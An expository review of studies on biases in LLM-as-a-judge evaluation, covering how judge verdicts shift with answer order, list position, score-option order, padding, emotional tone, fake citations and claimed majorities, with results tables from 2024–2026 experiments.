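The similarity of two texts may not be a good measure of how close they are in quality, and Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) show why in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. They had four language models summarise 200 science articles from *The Guardian*, keeping the summaries of each article to about the same length. Four judges then compared the summaries in both orders and had to pick a winner. The researchers also varied whether the article came before or after the two summaries in the prompt.

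Each judge compared 1,200 pairs in each layout and changed its verdict on 24% to 53% of them when the answers swapped places. The table shows how often the same slot won in both orders.

| Judge | Article first: first slot won twice | Article first: second slot won twice | Summaries first: first slot won twice | Summaries first: second slot won twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
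| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

In seven of the eight settings, the model favoured the slot next to the article, which was the first slot when the article came first and the second when it came last. The exception was GPT-4o-mini with the article first. Moving the article to the end was enough to turn DeepSeek-V3.1's very strong preference for the first slot into a preference for the second.

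GPT-OSS-120b's result with the summaries first is weak evidence for this pattern. The two slots differed by only one percentage point. The judge also changed about 15% of its verdicts when given an identical prompt again, so noise could account for much of its 24% flip rate in that layout. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed fewer than 5% of their verdicts between repeats, so noise explains little of their flipping.

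The researchers then checked whether the judges flipped on the most similar summaries. They used an embedding model to turn each summary into a list of numbers, then measured the cosine similarity between the lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Flipped pairs averaged 0.876, negligibly higher than the 0.868 for consistent pairs. A second measure, which compares who does what to whom in each text, also showed a negligible difference, with 0.375 for flipped pairs and 0.371 for consistent pairs.

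Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they cannot find a clear difference in quality. On this view, nearly all the summaries were so close in quality that swapping the order could change the verdict on any pair. The flip rates fit that explanation, but the study had no human ratings, so it cannot show that the summaries were equally good.

The similarity result is compatible with the threshold model, because answers with similar wording can differ in quality. Two summaries of a drug trial might differ only in whether they say the drug raised or lowered the risk of a stroke, but only one would be correct. Two accurate summaries might share few phrases and still be equally useful. Identical texts are a special case, because a judge can recognise them and declare a tie. When Gondara and colleagues gave judges two copies of the same answer, DeepSeek-V4-Flash declared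 a tie 95.8% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B 99.6%, although both tended to favour the second slot when the answers were different. The third judge, Nemotron, declared a tie only 42.3% of the time and mostly favoured the first slot.

*Tampered ML* (2026) ran a test similar to the drug-trial example. It planted a flaw in designs for machine learning research and asked models to choose between the original and the altered version. The models often picked the original in one order but not the other. The researchers suspected that the correct picks were lucky guesses, so they had another model read the explanations given in the successful order. For the more capable judges, more than 86% of those explanations identified the planted flaw, with 92.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

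This result shows a limit of the threshold model, which assumes that a judge detects the same quality gap in both orders. Here the judges often identified the flaw in one order but chose the flawed design in the other. Order may have affected whether they detected the flaw or how much weight they gave it. A fixed bonus for one slot would not account for either effect.

### Why studies from 2026 disagree

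*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* concludes that position bias "has almost disappeared" from the language model judges of 2026, but other recent results look very different. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on a quarter to three quarters of 1,120 pairs, depending on the judge. In *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz (2026) had four models make 8,000 comparisons between definitions from dictionaries and from the same four models. The definition shown first won 65.7% of the time.

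| Study | Judges | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* | Five models of 2026 | Preferred and rejected answers to 439 questions | Excess of at most 6 percentage points |
| Norman and colleagues | 17 models of 2024 to 2026 | MT-Bench answers | Flip rates such as 3.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 18.9% for Qwen 3 8B |
| Brocai and Becker | Six small models | Closest quarter of CLEAR | Flip rates of 27% to 91% |
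| Zarei and colleagues | Four models of 2024 and 2025 | Summaries of similar length | Flip rates of 24% to 53% |
| *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* | Three small models | 1,120 pairs of answers | Flip rates of 25% to 76% |
| Piaget and colleagues | Four models | Dictionary definitions | First slot won 65.7% |

The closeness of the pairs probably explains part of the disagreement. Two competent definitions of the same word give a judge little reason to prefer one, and so do two summaries of the same article at the same length. A pair with one preferred and one rejected answer should more often have a clear winner. Neither the definition study nor the summary study measured quality independently, so this explanation is only likely. The definitions may also have looked less equal to the judges than to a reader, since one judge favoured its own definitions by as much as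 73 percentage points.

The measures also differ, because a flip rate includes verdicts that change when the same prompt is repeated, while an excess leaves them out. On the 439 questions, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B each changed about 9% of their verdicts on repetition. A judge like these with an excess of 6 points would flip on about 15% of pairs, which is within the range that Norman and colleagues found. Judges in the summary study also had to pick a winner, whereas MT-Bench allows ties.

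Closer pairs and different measures cannot explain the whole difference, because the same 439 questions produced excesses of 37 and 21 points for two judges from 2024. Newer judges depended less on order on those questions. In the threshold model, their slot bonus could be smaller, or they could be better at identifying the stronger answer. A flip rate cannot distinguish these explanations, since doubling both the bonus and every gap would leave all the verdicts unchanged.

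Results from Norman and colleagues suggest that a judge's ability to see the difference between two answers affects how often it changes its verdict when they are swapped. On JudgeBench's pairs of right and wrong answers, Qwen 3 8B flipped about twice as often as on MT-Bench, while Claude Opus 4.6 flipped slightly less often. A pair can be a close call for a weak judge that cannot work out the answer, even when a strong judge sees a clear winner.

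The low figures therefore show that recent judges rarely flip on pairs they can tell apart, but the slot bonus may still exist. Testing for it would require running the newest judges on answers of known and nearly equal quality. Brocai and Becker used school texts and essays because they knew of no collection of chatbot answers with a suitable quality measure for each one.

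## Position tests with lists of candidates or score options

When a judge compares three or more answers at once, a single swap doesn't cover every order. Three answers can appear in six orders, and n answers in n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), so experimenters have to choose which to test. They often rotate the list, so that answers A, B and C appear as ABC, BCA and CAB, and each answer fills each slot once. The table shows how many prompts a judge has to process per question.

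| Answers | All orders | Rotations | Rotations of the list and its reverse | Every pair in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 120 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 10 | 20 | 90 |

List prompts are longer than pairwise prompts, so they save less than the number of prompts suggests. Ten rotations of a ten-answer list contain 100 answers in total, compared with 180 for every pair in both orders.

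Rotations also don't balance the order within each pair of answers. A comes before B in two of the three rotations above, and in nine of ten when the list has ten answers. If the judge favours whichever of two similar answers it reads first, A keeps an advantage. Rotating the reversed list as well (CBA, BAC, ACB) removes this advantage.

### Adding a third or fourth answer

A judge is consistent on a list if it picks the same answer in every rotation. Consistency gets harder as the list grows, even for a judge that ignores order. A judge choosing at random would be consistent on half of all pairs, one in nine lists of three, and one in 625 lists of five.

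Shi and colleagues tested four judges on lists of three MT-Bench answers. GPT-4o's consistency was 68%, compared with 76% on pairs, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell from 70% to 34%. Consistency on these lists requires three matching verdicts instead of two, which could explain some of the fall. If a judge picks its favourite answer with the same probability each time and otherwise picks another at random, GPT-4o's 76% on pairs implies a probability of 0.86, which would give about 64% on lists of three.

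| Judge | Pairs | Lists of three | Expected for lists of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 67% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 70% | 34% | 55% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | 55% | 42% |

Only GPT-3.5-Turbo did much worse than expected, and it also failed to give a usable verdict 12% of the time. The estimate is rough because a judge's verdicts on the same answers are not independent. The two tests also used different answers, since every pair included one by Vicuna-13B, while the answers in the lists came from nine randomly chosen models.

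The direction of the bias is harder to determine from these lists because Shi and colleagues counted a preference for either the second or the third slot as recency. A judge that chose the three slots equally often would therefore seem to favour later answers. GPT-4o's preference fairness was −0.12 on pairs and 0.18 on lists, but this is weak evidence that its bias changed direction.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, found a steeper fall in consistency. With two answers, their six judges kept between 57% and 83% of their verdicts when the order changed. With three or four answers, most of the judges kept fewer than half. Chance explains little of this fall, because the researchers compared only two verdicts for each list, whatever its length. A judge that picked its favourite 87% of the time would give the same verdict twice on about 77% of pairs and 76% of lists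 of four.

The best two of four answers will often be closer in quality than two picked at random, and judges change their verdicts most often when answers are close, which could explain part of the fall. The result therefore doesn't show that the judges' preference for particular positions became stronger.

### Correlating slot with rank

If the judge ranks the whole list, researchers can shuffle the answers and correlate each answer's slot with its rank. With 1 as the best rank, a positive correlation means earlier answers tend to do better. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), the correlation was 0.047 over 15,000 rankings of five answers. Depending on its slot, an answer was ranked first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, compared with 20% if order had no effect. That spread is small, but it is unlikely to be due to chance with so many rankings.

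A correlation between slot and rank can miss a bias against the middle of the list. If the average ranks for slots 1 to 5 were 2, 3.5, 4, 3.5 and 2, the correlation would be zero, even though answers in the middle did much worse. The share of first places that go to each slot is a useful second check.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, used a related measure to compare ways of asking for a ranking. They gave GPT-4o six or seven answers and prompted it either to rank them directly or to judge every pair first and then rank them, all in the same reply. For each pair of answers, they correlated the distance between the answers' positions in the prompt with the judge's preference.

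| Source of the preferences | Bias: Nectar | Bias: RM-Bench | Bias: MT-Bench | Accuracy: Nectar | Accuracy: RM-Bench | Accuracy: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise verdicts | 0.086 | 0.079 | 0.033 | 80.4% | 62.1% | 80.8% |
| List written after those verdicts | 0.092 | 0.100 | 0.041 | 82.2% | 62.4% | 83.7% |
| List written directly | 0.118 | 0.105 | 0.056 | 86.1% | 69.9% | 86.8% |

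The direct list was the most biased on all three datasets and also the most accurate. GPT-4o favoured earlier answers in every case, but the correlations were weak, so order probably caused only a small share of its errors. Writing out the pairwise verdicts reduced the bias slightly but apparently introduced more errors of other kinds. The Nectar accuracies deserve less weight because the "correct" labels were GPT-4o's own verdicts on separate pairs.

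On MT-Bench, the direct list was about as accurate as GPT-4o's ordinary pairwise comparisons in both orders, which reached 87.3% at best. Ranking six answers takes 30 prompts with those pairwise comparisons and one with the list. For a judge as good as GPT-4o, a single list can be a reasonable choice despite the list's larger position bias.

### Long lists

Most research on longer lists comes from search and recommendation. A fast program finds candidates, such as passages that might answer a query, and then a language model puts them in a better order. As when judging chatbot answers, the model has to compare many texts in one prompt.

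*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) tested models on lists of up to 160 candidates, with the correct ones spread evenly over the slots. As the lists grew, the models' choices shifted towards the start, and smaller models favored early slots especially strongly. Tests with reversed numbering indicated that the order of the candidates mattered more than the numbers assigned to them.

Passage rankers can also do worse when the relevant passage appears late in the list. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found this with existing rankers in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, where they placed a relevant passage in each slot from 1 to 20. They partly attribute the problem to the training data, in which relevant passages were mostly near the top because a search program had already sorted them.

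In ordinary search, favouring early slots can help a ranker because the passages there are more likely to be relevant. Shuffling the passages removes that pattern, and one ranker's average score over ten collections fell from 51.6 to 49.8 out of 100 as a result. A version trained to depend less on position fell only from 52.4 to 52.0, though it did worse than some rivals when the relevant passage was in the first few slots. A judge that sees chatbot answers in random order has no such reason to favour early slots.

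Other models favour different parts of the list, so there is no general rule about which slots gain. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) tested small open models on ranking films and books in lists of 15, 25 and 50. Llama 3.2 3B put films from later slots in its top five more often than films from earlier ones. *Found in the Middle* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used lists of 20 shuffled passages and measured how often models reversed the order of two passages. An unbiased ranker would do so equally often in all parts of the list. GPT-3.5 reversed pairs unusually often near the middle, and GPT-4 did so near the end.

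Many rankers handle long lists with a sliding window. *RaCT* (2024) describes a typical setting, in which the model ranks 20 passages at a time and the window moves by 10. With 100 passages, a ranker working from back to front starts with passages 81–100, then ranks the best ten of those together with passages 71–80, and so on, reaching the top of the list after nine prompts.

This procedure can compound a bias against late slots. The ten passages that survive one window enter the next in slots 11 to 20, behind ten new ones. A relevant passage that starts near the end of the list must rank in the top half of eight windows in a row to reach the last one. If it had a 5% chance of being wrongly left behind each time, it would reach the last window 66% of the time. *Sliding Windows Are Not the End* (2024) found that ranking the full list in one prompt was more efficient, and also more accurate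 after extra training.

### Combining many shuffles into one ranking

Tang and colleagues proposed a correction called permutation self-consistency, which works as follows:

1. Shuffle the list at random several times, keeping the instructions the same. The researchers used 20 shuffles.
2. Have the model rank each shuffled list.
3. Match the positions in each reply to the original items.
4. Find the central ranking, which is the one that disagrees with the 20 rankings on the fewest pairs in total.

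Suppose three shuffles produce the rankings A-B-C, B-A-C and A-C-B. The ranking A-B-C disagrees with the second on the order of A and B, and with the third on the order of B and C, for a total of two disagreements. Every other ranking has a higher total, so A-B-C is the central ranking. Checking every possible ranking soon becomes impractical as the list grows, but faster algorithms exist.

The researchers tested the method on sorting tasks with known answers and on search passages. The sorting scores below are Kendall correlations with the correct order, multiplied by 100. The passage scores, also out of 100, are higher when relevant passages are nearer the top.

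| Task | Model | Typical single ranking | 20 shuffles combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting ten sums by value | GPT-3.5 | 64.0 | 75.2 |
| Sorting ten sums by value | GPT-4 | 83.5 | 89.6 |
| Putting scrambled sentences in order | GPT-4 | 88.4 | 90.5 |
| Ranking 20 passages from a basic search | GPT-4 | 60.9 | 64.9 |
| Ranking 20 passages from a stronger search | GPT-4 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| Ranking 100 passages from a stronger search | RankVicuna | 74.6 | 74.1 |

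Scores rose in all the sorting tests and in 13 of 16 passage tests. RankVicuna gained little overall, probably because its training had already included shuffled lists. On average, five shuffles gave 67% of the improvement that 20 gave.

Tang and colleagues proved that the central ranking approaches the true one as shuffles are added, provided the model always gets some pairs right and its other mistakes are random. A judge that prefers long answers breaks the second condition because it would make the same mistake in every shuffle, and combining the rankings would preserve that mistake. The researchers suggested using the method to evaluate answers but did not test it for that purpose.

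Bito and colleagues compared a similar method, which combines three shuffles, with two other corrections. When Llama 3.2 3B ranked lists of 25 films without any correction, two rankings of the same list, presented in different orders, disagreed on about 18% of pairs. Combining three shuffles reduced this to 13%. Repeatedly picking the best film, removing it and reshuffling the rest reduced it to 9% but took 25 prompts.

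The remaining correction estimated the effect of each slot in advance and adjusted for it. It made films from different slots about equally likely to reach the top five, and it put a relevant film there more often than the other methods did. But its rankings disagreed on 44% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from random ordering. A ranking method can therefore treat slots equally and still be unreliable, just as a pairwise judge can often change its verdict without favouring either slot.

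### The order of score options

When a judge scores a single answer, its prompt may list the possible scores with a description of each. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that the order of this list affects the score.

In an ordinary prompt, 5 usually comes last, so a judge that often picks the last option might be giving high scores because the answers are good. To separate position from score, the researchers used ten orders for a five-point scale: the five rotations of 1-2-3-4-5 and the five of 5-4-3-2-1. Each score appeared in each position twice, so a judge that ignored order would pick each position 20% of the time. They tested six open models, including two sizes of Qwen3.5 from 2026.

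The table shows how often each judge picked the first and last options when scoring news summaries from SummEval. It also shows how much the correlation with human ratings improved when the researchers averaged scores across ten different orders instead of across ten runs in the normal order. HANNA is a collection of stories.

| Judge | First option | Last option | Improvement, SummEval | Improvement, HANNA |
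|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 0.083 | 0.075 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 0.018 | 0.021 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 0.050 | −0.009 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 0.035 | −0.004 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 0.027 | 0.070 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that averaging improves agreement with people mainly when the judge is strongly biased. The results on HANNA fit this conclusion better than those on SummEval, where Gemma 3 27B had by far the strongest bias but gained less than Qwen3.5-9B. Averaging also turns whole-number scores into finer ones, which could improve the correlation even for an unbiased judge.

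Ten random orders of the options worked about as well as the ten balanced ones. Three balanced orders gave 70% of the full improvement and five gave 87%, while repeating the normal order ten times gave only 8%. Telling the judge to ignore the order hardly changed the bias. Adding two worked reference points, one for each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third.

When a prompt asks for several scores at once, the order of the criteria can also affect the scores. Xu and colleagues changed the order of criteria such as coherence and fluency, and the average score for one criterion moved by as much as 0.80 points on the five-point scale. Averaging over different orders again improved agreement with human ratings for some judges but not others.

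These shifts can change which answer wins. Three of the datasets had four candidate answers per question, and averaging scores over the ten orders of score options changed the top-scoring answer on 15% to 41% of questions, depending on the judge and dataset. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no overall preference for any position, changed its top choice on 21% to 38% of questions. Ties may account for some of these changes, because four answers scored in whole numbers from 1 to 5 will often share the top score, and small differences in the averages can then separate them.

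## One set of bias tests run on judges of 2024 and 2026

In 2024, Ye and colleagues built a set of tests called CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases), which applies the logic of the swap test to other cues. Each test adds or changes one cue in a pair of answers, one of which is already labelled as better. In October 2026, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff ran most of these tests on judges from 2024 and 2026, giving every judge the same prompts (*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*).

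### How CALM makes its pairs and cues

CALM uses two main sets of pairs. The first has about 500 maths and science questions with definite answers. For each question, GPT-4-Turbo wrote two correct answers of similar length, one clear and one less clear. One question is about the price of a pen that costs $1 less than a magazine, which costs half as much as a $4 book. Both answers reach $1, but the worse one uses slang, such as calling the reader "dude", where the better one uses plain sentences.

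The second set is the 439 questions, with preferred and rejected answers, mentioned in the discussion of close pairs. They range from code to role play and come from collections made for training chatbots on preferences.

GPT-4-Turbo also wrote four of the cues:

- padding that repeats what the answer already says
- a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone
- a fake citation of a book, a web address or a famous person
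- nonsensical reasoning that still ends in the right result

The other cues come from fixed templates. They swap the answers, replace "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" with model names, add a statement that 60% to 90% of people prefer one answer, or add a note about an assistant's favourite food or identity. Three more tests cover the judge's own reasoning and answers.

The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the change. The verdict should change only in the test of nonsensical reasoning, which makes the better answer worse.

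### What the judges of 2024 did

Ye and colleagues tested six judges, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The judges kept 88% to 98% of their verdicts when the worse answer was padded, but only 65% to 80% when one answer had an emotional tone. On the preference pairs, they kept 66% to 87% when a fake citation was added and 61% to 79% when they were told that a majority preferred one answer.

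Some of these changes had nothing to do with the cue. GPT-4-Turbo kept 85.8% of its verdicts when the prompt named the models and 85.6% when the original prompt was repeated, so the names had no measurable effect. Without the repeat run, the change in one verdict in seven would have looked like bias.

Single examples can mislead in the same way. In one case study, GPT-4-Turbo compared two descriptions of the taste of fresh bread. It first picked answer A and praised it for mentioning butter and the aroma, although those details were in answer B. When the prompt added that 70% of people preferred B, it picked B and praised the same details. The judge may have followed the majority, or it may have confused the two answers the first time.

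### The 2026 rerun

Lukassen and colleagues ran nine of CALM's twelve tests, leaving out the three about the judge's own reasoning and answers. CALM's released pairs always show the better answer first, which would make a judge that favours the first slot look accurate, so the researchers shuffled the order. They also had GPT-4-Turbo write new citations, because most of the released ones seemed to belong to other answers.

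They then added three tests of their own. Two added padding or citations to the better answer, which CALM had mostly left unchanged. The third added a neutral note saying that one of the assistants identifies as a software engineer, to measure the effect of adding any note at all.

Seven of the fifteen judges were language models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and five models from 2026 (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B). The other eight were typed decision models, which give a probability for each of a question's fixed options. The best known of these is Jev, which the company TypeSafe introduced in September 2026. According to *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), Jev also returns the most probable option and a confidence value, which is 0 when the probability is split evenly and 1 when it is all on one option.

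Most decision models are language models with further training for this task. They are attractive as judges because they are cheap. The median language model of 2026 cost 37 times as much per judgment as the median decision model and took six times as long, mostly because it wrote an explanation.

### Subtracting the verdicts that change anyway

To calculate the excess, Lukassen and colleagues sent every original prompt twice. The share of verdicts that stay the same on repetition is the consistency rate, and

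excess = consistency rate − robustness rate

Suppose a judge changes 10 of 100 verdicts when the prompt is repeated and 26 when one answer gets a fake citation. Its consistency rate is 90%, its robustness rate is 74%, and the excess of changes with the citation over changes with repetition is 16 verdicts per 100.

The true effect of the citation could be slightly larger. If the citation alone would change 20 verdicts, random variation would change about 2 of them back and also change 8 of the other 80. The researcher would see 18 + 8 = 26 changes, and the excess would again be 16 instead of 20. The excess therefore understates a cue's effect when the judge is inconsistent, but only slightly for most of these judges.

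The robustness rate alone can rank judges in the wrong order. After an identity note, the decision model Kev 4B kept 91% of its verdicts and Claude Haiku 5.5 kept 89%, so Kev looks slightly more robust. But Kev never changed a verdict on repetition, while Haiku changed about 9%. Subtracting those changes leaves an excess of 9 for Kev and 2 for Haiku. Of the eleven tests in which the verdict should not change, the median decision model looked more robust than the median 2026 language model in eight by the robustness rate, but in only three by the excess.

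Lukassen and colleagues argue that the excess never overstates a bias if random changes are as common on altered prompts as on repeated ones. This condition may not hold for every judge, since some change more verdicts after a meaningless edit than after a repetition, as the first section described. As a rough check, the neutral note had an excess between −1 and 5, so an excess of a few points for another cue may only reflect sensitivity to added text. The researchers count an excess as a bias only if its whole 95% confidence interval is above 5.

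### Results by cue

The table shows the excess per 100 verdicts, with the lowest and highest values for each group of newer judges. For nonsensical reasoning, it shows how many flawed answers the judge failed to react to, adjusted for chance.

| Cue | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five language models of 2026 | Eight decision models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 | 8 to 24 |
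| Padding on the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 10 |
| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 | 2 to 14 |
| Emotional tone on either answer | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 | 24 to 39 |
| Citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 | 8 to 18 |
| Citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 | 8 to 38 |
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 | 3 to 27 |
| Names of models | 10 | 6 | 1 to 6 | 2 to 21 |
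| Nonsensical reasoning | 35 | 1 | 2 to 10 | 1 to 12 |
| Note about food | 4 | 5 | 1 to 7 | 1 to 6 |
| Note about identity | 4 | 3 | 0 to 2 | 2 to 9 |
| Neutral note | 4 | 4 | −1 to 2 | 2 to 5 |

The biggest improvement was in position bias, which in GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o had favoured the first slot. However, the results for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B are less certain than the others. Both had an excess of 6, with confidence intervals reaching 9 and 10, so the test does not rule out a modest position bias in either model. CALM's pairs have also been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen some of them in training.

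The 2026 models also reacted little to claims of majority support and to model names. In the name test, the researchers labeled the worse answer with the name of a strong current model and the better answer with the name of an older, weaker one, so a judge that trusts reputation would tend to pick the worse answer. Identity notes changed no more verdicts than the neutral note. This is only weak evidence that the judges treat groups fairly, because a note stating an assistant's identity is very different from a name or dialect in a real text.

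### Why it matters which answer has the cue

A judge can react to a cue in two ways, and each does harm in only one place.

| | Cue on the worse answer | Cue on the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| The judge rewards the cue | Accuracy falls | Accuracy rises |
| The judge punishes the cue | Accuracy rises | Accuracy falls |

CALM padded only the worse answer, which revealed the bias of GPT-3.5 Turbo because that judge rewards padding. The newer judges mostly punish padding, so padding the worse answer should make them more accurate. But if a judge already picks the better answer almost every time, its accuracy can rise only slightly. The newer judges therefore looked almost unbiased until Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer.

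The next table shows how often the judges picked the better answer.

| Judge | Citation: before | Citation: on worse | Citation: on better | Padding: before | Padding: on worse | Padding: on better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 47% | 65% | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 75% | 48% | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59% | 94% | 27% | 94% | 98% | 75% |
| Median language model of 2026 | 67% | 89% | 31% | 97% | 98% | 85% |
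| Median decision model | 66% | 81% | 41% | 99% | 99% | 94% |

GPT-6.1 Sol mostly picked whichever answer had no citation. Its accuracy was 94% when the citations were on the worse answers, which would look like excellent judgment if that were the only test, but 27% when they were on the better answers. Averaged over the two placements, it picked the answer without a citation more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% if citations had no effect.

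CALM describes authority bias as giving too much credit to sources. In the 2026 tests, only GPT-3.5 Turbo favored citations overall. GPT-4o and all the newer judges penalized them.

It is unclear whether the judges were wrong to penalize these citations. GPT-4-Turbo invented them, and some are absurd. One question is about the last step in a bird's growth, and the answer is that it leaves the nest. In the added citation, Nelson Mandela repeats that answer word for word in a 1994 interview and calls it a metaphor for autonomy. Fabricated quotes like this had the largest effect, and a careful human reader might also trust an answer less after seeing one. The test would need real, relevant citations to show whether newer judges are biased against citations in general.

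The accuracy figures for citations also depend on labels that may be wrong. The pairs come from collections made for training, and some rejected answers may be as good as the preferred ones. Wrong labels could explain why the judges agreed with the labels only about two thirds of the time even without a citation. They do not affect the excess, because it compares each judge only with itself.

### Emotional tone

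Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone had the largest effect of any cue. The median language model of 2026 picked that answer 97% of the time before the rewrite and 30% afterwards. The median decision model fell from 99% to 42%, and GPT-4o from 99% to 38%. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the least affected, falling from 87% to 71%. Rewriting the worse answer in an emotional tone hardly changed accuracy.

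Ye and colleagues found the same asymmetry in 2024. GPT-4o kept 34% of its verdicts when they rewrote the better answer to sound sad, and 98% when they rewrote the worse one that way.

A cheerful tone in the better answer changed the fewest verdicts. The median language model of 2026 kept 56% of its verdicts when that answer was cheerful, compared with 25% when it was sad, 24% when it was fearful and 20% when it was angry.

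In these figures, a verdict counts as wrong if the judge no longer prefers the answer that was better before the rewrite. But both answers in each pair are correct and differ mainly in clarity, which an emotional rewrite can also reduce. One angry answer about the price of two cars includes the line "Do I have to spell it out for you?" A user might reasonably prefer a calm answer in slang to it. Lukassen and colleagues did not have people compare the rewritten pairs, and they accept that measuring how much of the effect comes from tone would require rewrites of equal clarity.

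For the language models of 2026, differences between prompts accounted for about 90% of the variation in whether a verdict changed, which suggests that some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none. The comparison between years is more reliable because all the judges saw the same rewrites. The newer judges reacted nearly as strongly as GPT-4o or more strongly.

### Biases that appear in decision models

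All eight decision models had a position bias, even though they were instructed to ignore the order of the answers. The excess ranged from 8 for Jev and Perplexity Decider to 24 for Tev1 4B. Noise explains little of this, because six of the eight repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on these pairs. The preferred position varied by model, with five favouring the second.

Clef, a decision model made from Qwen3.8-27B, changed 13.9% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, and Qwen changed 14.8%. Clef's excess was 14 and Qwen's was 6, because Qwen also changed many verdicts when the prompt was repeated. Moving an answer to the second slot made Clef pick it 7 to 9 percentage points more often and Qwen 6 to 8 points less often. Clef's larger excess therefore doesn't show that turning a language model into a decision model brings position bias back.

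The results for claimed majorities are better evidence that the conversion can add a bias. The excess was 6 for Qwen, 27 for Clef and 26 for Perplexity Decider, which is also based on Qwen3.8-27B. The study cannot show whether the extra training, the format of the request or the missing explanation caused the difference.

Order also affected decision models in other tests. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested 14 of them, including newer versions of some of the same models. On JudgeBench, the strongest models changed 7.7% to 12.9% of their verdicts when the answers were swapped, while Kev 4B changed 38.6%. That is about twice Kev's rate on CALM's preference pairs, perhaps because a small model often cannot tell which of JudgeBench's answers is correct. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports that reordering the options turned many more correct decisions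 into errors than asking again with the same order did, even for models that rarely changed a decision when asked again.

The two kinds of judge tended to fail on the same prompts. When a cue changed one judge's verdict, it also changed the verdict of a judge of the other kind 27% of the time on average, compared with 10% when the first judge's verdict stayed the same. A language model is therefore a poor safeguard against a decision model's mistakes when both are given the same misleading cue.

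A decision model's probability can warn of some errors, since most cues mainly changed close calls. But an emotional tone on the better answer changed about half of the verdicts given with a probability above 0.9, and a citation on it changed 14%. For the median decision model, an emotional tone, a swap, a claimed majority or a citation on the worse answer each moved the probability by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts while the verdict stayed the same. Counting changed verdicts misses these shifts, but they would affect a new model trained with the probability as a reward.

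## Experiments that change only length or formatting

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether judges prefer an answer that is longer only because it repeats itself. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and inserted the reworded list above the original, so that every point in the list appeared twice. Three judges then compared each padded answer with its original, and a judge failed if it preferred the padded one.

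Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). With so few answers, GPT-4's true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 27%, but the difference from the other two judges is too large to be due to chance.

The test can detect only a preference for longer answers, so a judge that always picked the shorter answer, however incomplete, would get a perfect score.

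### Padding and truncation

Testing whether a language model judge favors length or completeness requires two kinds of answer pairs. In padding pairs, the longer answer adds words but no content, while in truncation pairs, the shorter answer leaves out something useful.

| What the judge rewards | Original or padded answer | Complete or truncated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Padded | Complete |
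| Completeness | Original, or a tie | Complete |
| Brevity | Original | Truncated |
| None of these | Tie | Tie |

Testing whether a judge rewards completeness or just length requires both padding pairs and truncation pairs, because padding pairs alone can't rule out a preference for short answers and truncation pairs alone can't rule out a preference for long ones.

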